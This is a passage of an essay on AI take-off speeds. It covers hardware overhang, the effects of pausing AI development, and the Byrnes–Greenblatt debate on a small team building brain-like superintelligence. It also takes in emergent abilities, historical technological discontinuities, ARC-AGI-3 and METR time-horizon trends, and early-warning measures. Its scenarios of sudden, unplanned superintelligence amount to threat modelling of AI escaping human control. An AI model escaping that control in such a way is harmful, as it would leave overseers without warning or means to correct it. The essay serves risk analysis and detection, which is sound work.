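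According to the essay, inference costs were falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that is 1,000 times too expensive becomes affordable in three years. In the table above, a factor of 1,000 cancelled out twenty years of hardware growth, but that calculation assumed that the cost of running a copy stayed fixed. Heavy inference use therefore probably delays the overhang by a few years rather than removing it.

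### Does a halt build up an overhang?

If having hardware ready before the software makes a hard take-off more likely, a halt in AI development might do the same. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" to mean how much leading laboratories could quickly increase their systems' abilities, especially through larger training runs, if they wanted to and were allowed to. One question it raises is whether laboratories would resume their old rate of progress after a halt or catch up to where they would have been without it.

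In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how catching up could work. In the model, going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes 18 months at full speed. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research.

If the laboratory stops for the first twelve months, the passage ends at about month 23, according to Gan's formula. The halt delays the end by only five months and shortens the passage from 18 months to 11.

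In Gan's scenario this halt still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime, because the laboratory waits with a fairly harmless model and later spends less time with dangerous ones. A twelve-month halt that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the model is already dangerous by then. These results assume that the danger of each advance doesn't depend on how quickly it comes. People who worry about an overhang fear that it does, so the results don't address their concern. Gan acknowledges that risk could rise if faster progress is disproportionately dangerous.

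Growing hardware also makes an agreement between rivals harder to maintain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) imagines a country whose AI is six months behind the leader's. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If both stop for two years and the follower then secretly resumes, it needs only 5.74 months, because by then it has far more computing power. As the pause goes on, the leader has less and less time to notice and respond.

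*Pausing software alone.* *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, makes a different case against a halt. It measures AI capability as

capability = log(spending) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

and has an explosive take-off begin at a fixed level of capability. If researchers stop improving software, AI reaches this level later, through bigger budgets and better chips, and many software improvements remain undiscovered. The first AI researchers can then find them quickly. There are also more of these AI researchers, because larger training runs leave room for more copies. In the model, 100 times as much spending on training allows ten times as many copies, which make software research about 3.2 times as fast.

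The author simulates faster growth in spending rather than a pause itself, and argues that a software pause would have similar effects. When spending grows three times as fast before the take-off, the top speed of the take-off rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude of capability a year. With the extra copies included, it rises from 24 to 52. The author calls these figures illustrative, set several inputs arbitrarily and spent 33 hours on the post. The model also measures only the top speed, so it doesn't show how much warning people would have. One commenter objected that the model treats the possible increase in spending as a fixed stock, when that stock doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips. On this view, the model undervalues using up some of the stock early.

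Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that it is safest for AGI to arrive soon and then take off slowly, partly because less spare computing power would have built up. Supporters add that only a few laboratories now need to coordinate and, like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, expect safety work to be worth more once powerful AI exists. But the speed of the take-off also depends on why AGI arrives early. Sandberg argues that an early take-off is soft because the software is ready before spare computing power has built up. In the forum post's model, the take-off is faster if AGI arrives sooner because of more spending on training, but can be slower if it arrives sooner because of better software.

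There is little historical evidence about what happens after a technology's progress halts. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* searches several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady rise, a pause and then a rapid return to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. In a later comment on the post, the author added that the tonnage of the US navy between the world wars seems to fit, and perhaps that of the Italian navy, but not those of the other great powers. One reply on the AI Impacts blog points out that AI might differ from most technologies, which can't advance during a pause because research has stopped, whereas the computing power that AI needs may keep getting cheaper.

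The effect of a halt therefore depends heavily on what it covers. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a long global halt, better algorithms have cut the number of operations needed to train an AI of a given ability by two-thirds each year. Suppose governments ban large training runs for five years but leave research and chip-making alone, and affordable computing power doubles every two years. The first run after the ban would then be about 1,400 times as effective as the last run before it. If research on algorithms stops as well, the factor is less than 6. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, hardware alone contributes a factor of 1,000, so the halt would have to limit chips too. In 2010, Sandberg considered deliberately slowing hardware progress, but doubted that anyone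 would want it.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing AI development without leaving hardware idle. Companies would move computing power from research that makes AI more capable to serving customers and safety work. In their illustration, the share for capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent. A company could quickly reverse this move, which would give it 3.4 times as much computing power for capability research. How fast companies are allowed to return to that research after a slowdown therefore matters more than whether hardware sits idle during it. If the rules let training runs grow only a little each year, even a large overhang would come into use slowly.

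### How much slack there is in 2026

Very little AI hardware stood idle for most of 2026. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that Anthropic began limiting use of its tools at busy times in March, and that OpenAI closed its video generator Sora to free computing power. The price of renting Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022, had risen by about 30 per cent since November. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis said there were not enough chips to fill the data centres under construction. In September, The Business Times' *AI slowdown calls from Anthropic, OpenAI may weigh on chip stocks* reported that demand for chips, energy and computing power still exceeded supply. Larsen and Dean's illustrative company leaves 7 per cent of its computing power idle, including spare machines, faults and newly delivered equipment.

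New computing capacity arrives slowly. Anthropic agreed in April to obtain up to five gigawatts of server capacity through Amazon, with nearly a fifth due by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory, two years to build a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, and four to five years to build Meta's larger Hyperion cluster.

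The shipping team in the opening scenario would struggle to rent enough machines for forty thousand copies in such a market, unless each copy needed very little computing power or the team could outbid other customers. A leading laboratory could instead switch its own machines to the new model. If Larsen and Dean's company put everything except its idle machines into capability research, it would have about 1.5 times as much computing power for that research. It would gain more from the copies of the model that the same machines could run once training ended.

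Slack could return if the boom ends. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) describes a market crash in November that wiped out some $3 trillion. In October the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Slower construction would mean less hardware in later years, but if companies fail after building their data centres, researchers with an unfashionable idea could rent the machines cheaply. That would resemble the conditions for Sandberg's late take-off much more closely than the shortage of 2026 does.

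This reasoning applies to AI that needs about as much hardware as today's leading models. Some researchers, including Steven Byrnes, expect that human-level AI could run on far less. If each copy needed only one gaming graphics chip of the kind sold before ChatGPT, a single year's production of those chips would be enough for about 100 million copies. The overhang for such an AI is already enormous, and a shortage of the newest chips would barely reduce it.

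### Estimating the overhang on a given path

Dividing the hardware a project can obtain within a chosen time by the hardware one copy needs gives a first estimate of the number of copies it can run. The estimate is worth making for both a week and a year, because a week tests for a hard take-off with no warning, while a year allows for new contracts and some construction.

The next table uses invented figures for a laboratory with 1,000 researchers and 500,000 chips that it can reassign within a week. The last column assumes that each copy is as good as one researcher, and it sets the exponent *λ* from the previous section to 0.6 to account for duplicated work in large teams.

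| Type of AI | Chips per copy | Copies within a week | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, normal thinking time | 8 | 62,500 | 12 times |
| Same model, 1,000 times the thinking | 8,000 | 62 | 1.04 times |
| New method that runs on one chip | 1 | 500,000 | 42 times |

The laboratory is the same size in all three rows, yet its research becomes 4 per cent faster in one case and 42 times as fast in another. These speeds are too high because they assume that the copies use every chip, leaving none for experiments. A fuller estimate would divide the hardware between copies and experiments.

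People often get the first number wrong by counting only idle machines, which leaves out those a laboratory can reassign. Others count every AI chip in the world, although one project could not get them all at short notice. A third mistake is to add the machines that trained the model to a total that already includes them.

The second number changes with time, so an estimate of it should include a date. The cost of the first demonstration may be accurate for the first month but a thousand times too high three years later.

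A gain in effective compute, which combines better software with more hardware, goes partly into running more copies of an AI and partly into improving each copy. Forethought cites a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain might mean 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.

A late arrival on its own isn't evidence of a large overhang. Much of the recent growth in AI hardware happened because companies found AI useful enough to pay for. If progress stalled for twenty years, investment might stall too, and computing power might double every five years instead of every two. The delay would then make it possible to run 16 copies rather than 1,024.

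## How an unplanned system could take off hard

A hundred million gaming chips matter little until somebody finds software that can run a human-level AI on one of them. Someone outside the leading laboratories may find it first, or a leading laboratory may build it without realising what it has. Either way, the result would be an unplanned system, an AI whose decisive ability its builders, or the leading projects, did not foresee.

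Such a system could come from a small group that discovers a better learning algorithm while the leading projects are pursuing another approach. It could also come from a large project, if a model built for one purpose turned out to have a far more important ability. The shipping team in the opening scenario combined these routes, since its nine members found a new method while trying only to improve forecasts of delays.

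### One gaming chip and a few researchers

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes the case for the small group. He assumes that large language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever their size or training, and that somebody will eventually find a different method that does, probably in 5 to 25 years. He doesn't defend this assumption in the essay. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with it and expect language models to improve smoothly until they are superintelligent.

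Byrnes takes the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as evidence that a better method exists. It has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit into the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change them between chimpanzees and humans. Yet this one design enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program with human abilities. Nobody has done this, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

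Byrnes guesses, based on his views about which computations the brain performs, that a human-level AI would need about one gaming graphics chip for both training and use. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what language models used in 2022, when training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. He expects researchers to actually use about ten H100 chips for a couple of weeks. Ten H100s running at their top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each would perform 1.2 × 10²² operations in two weeks, so the two estimates roughly agree. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford this.

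Byrnes's boldest estimate in the essay is that superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research after the new method first seems relevant to AGI. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models improve very quickly, the same stretch takes millions of person-years.

His reason is that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text. This makes them useful early, but it's unclear how they could get far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from nothing, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero's developers had to do a lot of work to get it to the level of a skilled player, but after that it needed little more than further training to go beyond it. He also expects a brain-like system to attract little attention until it can do something that language models can't, and to be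 nearly finished by then. Its builders could then make it larger and faster, copy it, and let the copies share what they learn.

Byrnes estimates that this stage would take between zero and two years. The upper end is the time fifteen people would need to do thirty person-years of work. The lower end is zero because a single training run might go from irrelevance to superintelligence within a week.

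None of this requires recursive self-improvement. Byrnes explains why with a relationship from Bostrom's book:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People who expect a hard take-off from language models usually think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI researchers will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once somebody has the right method, so an ordinary research team would be enough for a hard take-off. In the growth equation used earlier, his view implies a large pace constant *k*, and the returns exponent *r* hardly matters.

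He also expects the world to look fairly ordinary until the end. The group would not need investors to pay for a data centre, and its engineers would achieve more by improving an early version than by preparing it for customers. The economy would then not double over a four-year period before the take-off.

### Would the first version be so cheap?

Ryan Greenblatt wrote the most detailed reply, in the comments on the essay. He doesn't insist that language models will reach superintelligence either. He objects that the first working version of any new method will be poor, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, so only a project with a large data centre could train it. He expects such a project to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Closing the thousandfold gap would take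 much more work on algorithms, and meanwhile the AI would pass through intermediate levels that people could see and use.

In one training run, the Go program AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best in 25 hours, while the total computation it had used grew less than threefold. This seems to support Byrnes, but Greenblatt warns that comparisons within one run exaggerate the speed. He estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one in Go would take 30 to 300 times as much compute if developers chose the best model size at each level. He expects future AI to gain less from added compute as it reaches the level of the best people, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a gain as large as the one in Go, 5.5 standard deviations, would take nearly 40,000 times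 as much compute.

The difference matters for a small group. A team with ten H100s might manage to rent thirty times as many, but 40,000 times as many would be 400,000 chips, which it would have to get from a large company. The discovery would then no longer be secret.

Another commenter argued that because evolution proceeds in small steps, each of which has to help the animal, the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate innovations that are useful by themselves. If there are twenty, researchers might find a few, build a weak AGI, and then need years to find the rest. Somebody replied by comparing the brain to a modern steam engine. Engineers developed it from cruder engines that all worked, but a person who copies a finished one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes adds that a brain-like system with parts missing wouldn't impress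 anyone who already has language models. This seems right, because an AI with the abilities of a mouse would have few customers. But it doesn't show that the remaining pieces would take only 30 person-years to find.

Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about whether researchers could combine an early version with language models. Greenblatt thinks almost any method can benefit from imitating human data, which would make the early versions more useful and the take-off smoother. Byrnes replies that people don't learn by automatically repeating what they hear. A person confused by a remark says "huh?" instead of repeating it, and a reflex to repeat it would only get in the way of understanding.

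Some critics question whether the cortex is evidence for a much better algorithm. One commenter thinks the cortex does roughly what today's AI systems do when they build a model of the world that predicts what comes next. Another points out that several newer designs have matched the transformer, the design behind current language models, without clearly beating it. That would be odd if a much better algorithm were within easy reach, unless all these designs share a limit that the cortex doesn't have.

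Greenblatt gives about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. He gives a less extreme jump, worth at least two years of overall AI progress, a 10 per cent chance of happening before AI can fully automate AI research and a 20 per cent chance of happening at any point before extremely capable superintelligence.

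He also counts the enormous investment in AI as evidence for a slower take-off, because the slow take-off view predicted it and the "brain in a basement" view did not. He thinks this evidence favours a slower take-off by about two to one, which should lower someone's confidence in the sudden scenario from 50 per cent to 33 per cent, or from 90 per cent to 82 per cent.

The cortex is good evidence that an algorithm can learn a great deal from little experience. It is much weaker evidence about how a team would discover such an algorithm, which is what the 30 person-years depend on. Byrnes offers most of his figures as guesses. In July 2026, he added that improvements in language models accumulate slowly largely because the models use so much data and computing power, so the same wouldn't be true of a brain-like system. If he's wrong about that, developing the system would take a large group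 instead of the small one he expects.

### Abilities that nobody aimed for

Vernor Vinge described an extreme case of an unplanned hard take-off in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He suggested that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. He thought this would probably surprise even the researchers involved, who would protest that all their previous models had been lifeless and that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

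Computer networks have grown enormously since then, and none has begun to think. There was never much reason to expect this, because connecting computers does nothing to favour arrangements that think. Training, by contrast, strengthens whatever helps a model predict text or complete tasks, including abilities its developers didn't plan.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists dozens of abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as language models grew larger. On tasks such as adding three-digit numbers, small models did hardly better than chance, while models above a certain size did well, although nobody had designed them to do arithmetic. If abilities can appear this abruptly, a laboratory could train a slightly larger model and find that it has acquired a dangerous ability.

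Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. In one large collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the reported cases used one of two scores that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit in arithmetic, performance rose smoothly with the size of the model.

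A short calculation shows how this happens. If a task has *n* steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single error spoils the result, then the chance of success is *pⁿ*. For ten steps:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, but a test of complete answers shows almost no improvement until the model gets about 80 per cent of the steps right. Someone who measured single steps would have seen the improvement coming.

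The scoring explanation removes much of the mystery from these jumps, but they still matter because their practical effect can be sudden. If a dangerous task needs ten correct steps in a row, a system that gets only nine right fails. The abrupt column therefore shows when the system becomes dangerous, and people who track the smooth column can get some warning beforehand.

Scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump either. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many small models of each size on simple artificial tasks, changing only the random numbers that each run started from. Some runs learned a rule that worked on longer problems, while others of the same size did not. The chance of learning it rose gradually with model size, yet an individual series of increasingly large models could show a sharp jump, even with a continuous measure of error. These were toy tasks, so they don't show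 how often large models behave this way. But a laboratory usually trains its largest model only once, and it can't tell from that run whether the next will learn an ability that this one missed.

### Would somebody build a worse version first?

Christiano expects somebody to build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, because that is easier. He thinks the slightly worse AI would bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great, so no single system could bring the whole change. His argument applies to both kinds of surprise.

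Yudkowsky mainly disputes how much the worse version could do. He accepts that some measure of ability may rise smoothly, but thinks people often find the right measure only afterwards, and that it may have little to do with what they cared about at the time. Scott Alexander's account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. If it starts at 0.1, it reaches 24 after five years, 73 after six and 219 after seven. The growth rate never changes, but in a single year the system goes from being of little use to outperforming everyone.

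Yudkowsky also expected regulation and slow-moving institutions to keep weaker AI out of much of the economy, so that even useful AI wouldn't noticeably affect output. Events since 2021 count somewhat against this view, because companies have invested very large sums in AI well short of superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's favourite example is the step from chimpanzees to humans, in which a modest change in the brain had enormous consequences. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology. When people work hard on a goal, as AI companies do to make their products useful, they find and use the easy improvements early, which leaves fewer large gains for later.

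This reply is good for abilities that companies are trying to improve, but weaker for an unplanned system, because nobody has been competing to improve an ability that nobody was looking for. It is also weaker for a learning method that large companies have ignored. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could be very profitable, but offers wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as examples of ideas that people could have had much earlier.

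*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, narrows the dispute to whether ability will jump around human level even without self-improvement, since in its account both men expect an eventual intelligence explosion. When software is the limit, such a jump can happen because very few breakthroughs remain, so the last one is large, or because the last component is a "missing gear" without which the others do almost nothing. A computer copy of a human brain would probably jump in ability this way, since a copy that is 99 per cent finished is unlikely to have close to 99 per cent of a person's abilities.

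The map's tentative threshold for "few" is at most two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs. It also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who named four conceptual breakthroughs still to come, including real understanding of language. These counts depend heavily on what qualifies as a breakthrough, and the map does not yet have a settled definition.

Both positions are less absolute than they can sound in debate. According to Alexander, Christiano himself put the probability of a fast take-off at about one third.

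### How often technologies have jumped

History gives a rough idea of how often a technology leaps far ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers expanded until 2020, examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. They calculated how fast each trend had been progressing and how many years early each new record arrived. Suppose the last record was 600 units five years ago, and the trend has been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at that rate, achieved in five years, so it counts as a discontinuity of 95 years.

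They recorded every discontinuity of at least ten years. They called a discontinuity "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Sixty-three events caused the 88 discontinuities, and ten events caused all 14 of the large, robust ones. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, so 12 out of 38 trends is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. On average, a trend had one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years of data.

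Most of the jumps were in a single feature of a product, not in how well the product did its job. AI Impacts found 32 large discontinuities in 16 trends that tracked one feature, such as the size of a ship, but none in the six trends that came closest to measuring a product's performance. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, for example, greatly sped up short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Six trends are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's.

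*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) goes through the ten events one by one. Some had little to do with technical insight. For example, the Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. The jump may have been so large because no one had earlier wanted a gun that sacrificed accuracy and destructive power for range.

Two of the ten resemble the discovery Byrnes expects. Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as strong as TNT. By the time physicists recognised that such weapons were possible, they were already worth an enormous project. In superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, theorists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above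 about 30 kelvin. A new class of materials reached 30 kelvin in 1986 and more than 90 the next year. But nuclear weapons took a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices, so they are not a precedent for a small group making such a leap.

Two of the study's trends concern AI: the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the errors of image-recognition programs up to 2012, when AlexNet brought deep learning to wide attention. Neither jumped ahead by ten years' progress. However, the AlexNet comparison rests on only two earlier years of competition results, and ten years is a very high threshold in a field that moves this fast. A jump worth two years of AI progress, which Greenblatt gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance, wouldn't appear in the study.

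### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months

Scores on a recent AI test rose so quickly that the rise looks like a jump. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games, and the player isn't told their rules or goals. People can solve all of them, and an AI's score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, the best AI score in its paper was 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent for Astra in September, with the same basic software connecting the model to the games.

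The rise looks steadier when the models in between are included. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* quotes the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The last column divides each score by the difference between that score and 100 per cent, which stretches out the ends of the scale.

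| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Score divided by the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July | 7.8% | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 1.68 |

On this scale the steps are 17-fold, fivefold and fourfold, so Astra's is the smallest. The choice of scale is arbitrary, as it was with Elo ratings in chess. Still, anyone who followed the test through the summer had more warning than someone who saw only the first and last scores. But in March, nobody could tell from a score of 0.5 per cent how close the models were to playing well.

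The score also depends heavily on the "harness", the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, built around features OpenAI designed for its own models, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra scored up to 99.9 per cent in this second harness. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 per cent there, far more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

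TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from different harnesses. OpenAI also raised Sol's score on the public set of games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent by keeping its earlier reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. Strands Agents, which supplies agent software, claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, but if it is accurate, a model that officially scored 30 per cent could already play nearly perfectly in July.

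This may be the more important result for unplanned systems. Memory worked much like a missing gear. Sol's score nearly tripled without retraining, so a model already in wide use could gain an ability quickly because somebody wrote better software around it. The surprise was limited in this case because OpenAI already used both settings in its products.

With the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won. ARC Prize describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a leading model plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works. This is some evidence of a real threshold in ability, and ARC Prize calls Astra a noticeable step change.

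The games are small, though, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. A high score doesn't show that Astra can speed up AI research, so the jump is no evidence that a take-off has begun. It does bear on Byrnes's premise, because working out an unfamiliar situation without instructions is close to what he thinks language models lack, and he uses that term broadly enough to include Astra. But his own example, an AI that could found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, was much harder than these games.

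### Signs that would give early warning

Some past jumps were predictable to anyone watching the right trend. A missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, many times the speed of 1950s aircraft. Slower rockets couldn't make the crossing, so they didn't appear in the record of transatlantic speeds. Grace notes that someone who had followed rocket speeds separately could have predicted that the record would jump once a rocket was fast enough to cross.

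For a new learning algorithm, the equivalent trend is how quickly it improves with more computing power. Byrnes expects the method to look like a minor research field shortly before it succeeds, with a few good results and a few enthusiasts, so its sales and its rank on popular tests would reveal little. Suppose an established method halves its errors with every hundredfold increase in compute, while a new one starts with four times as many errors but halves them with every tenfold increase. The old method makes fewer errors in small experiments at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, but the new one catches up at 10,000 units. A researcher could predict this by plotting the results of the three small experiments. Funders and governments could ask for such plots from groups working on alternatives to language models.

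Other signs would be a small team matching a large laboratory's result with a hundredth of the computing power, or a theory of the cortex that suddenly produces useful software. It would also be worrying if several researchers in a promising minor field stopped publishing at about the same time. None of these signs is certain, and tracking chip purchases won't help much, because an order of ten H100s is too small for anyone to notice.

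A large laboratory's best precaution is to measure the steps of a dangerous task separately. In the ten-step example, a rise from 60 to 70 per cent on single steps is a clear warning, even though the score for complete answers is still below 3 per cent. The laboratory should also test its models with the best available harness, including memory and tools that it doesn't yet sell, and on subjects unrelated to the model's purpose. Repeating small training runs helps detect abilities that models acquire only by chance. If an ability appears in one run in twenty, a single run will probably miss it, but twenty runs have a 64 per cent chance of showing it at least once.

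A laboratory could also miss a hard take-off by testing too rarely. AlphaGo Zero passed through the top of the human range in 25 hours, so tests run only after training, or once a week during it, could miss a rise that fast. Testing every few hours would be expensive for a very large model but would cost little for a training run on ten chips, though the small group running it would have to think of doing so.

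## Measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development

To tell whether AI is speeding up its own development, we need to measure how fast AI improves and estimate how much of that speed is due to AI. We need the estimate because models can also improve faster when companies buy more chips or hire more people, and because AI can do much of a laboratory's work without making the laboratory much faster. Frequent testing can catch a new ability early, but it doesn't show whether AI is making the next improvement come sooner.

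### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave models the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, roughly of the form

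odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*b*,

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks and 80 per cent of four-hour tasks. It reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes, so nobody could rely on it for two days' work.

METR first found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, and later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on LessWrong, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. Ord similarly argues that the cheap gains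 from reinforcement learning are nearly over.

METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its original tasks were too short to test them. Anthropic quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure. Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of eight-hour tasks, and the task set contains hardly any longer ones. Its horizon is 32 hours if *b* is 1 but 128 hours if *b* is 0.5. Short tasks barely help to determine *b*, because the model solves nearly all of them.

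Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's January figures put the horizon of GPT-4 (2023) at 3.5 minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) at an hour. Models passed through the easier range between those dates, which may have made progress look too fast then but can't explain the rapid growth since.

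In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. AI research also needs judgement, so the time horizon for checkable tasks probably overstates how much of that research AI can do.

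### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so that Epoch AI can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. It later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, and the increase from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16 points a year. The best models therefore began to improve faster in 2024 and have kept roughly the same pace since.

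About five points on the index correspond to a doubling of METR's horizon at 80 per cent success, so 15 points a year means a doubling every four months. This matches METR's recent trend, but that is weak confirmation because both measures depend heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree represents the same amount of heat. The shape of the index's curve, straight or bent, therefore doesn't prove whether progress is steady or accelerating. The same problem affected Elo ratings in chess.

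The index also doesn't separate AI's contribution from laboratories' other inputs. Training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and staff numbers at leading laboratories grew two- or threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Because these inputs have grown so fast, steady progress is not evidence that AI could sustain the same pace alone.

### Tests and real work

OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares these data with the benchmark trends. He finds that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch index are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

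Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while a specialist who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. But if real tasks follow the same trend as the benchmarks, even the full 33-fold gap would put them only about 20 months behind, which is about five doublings at four months each.

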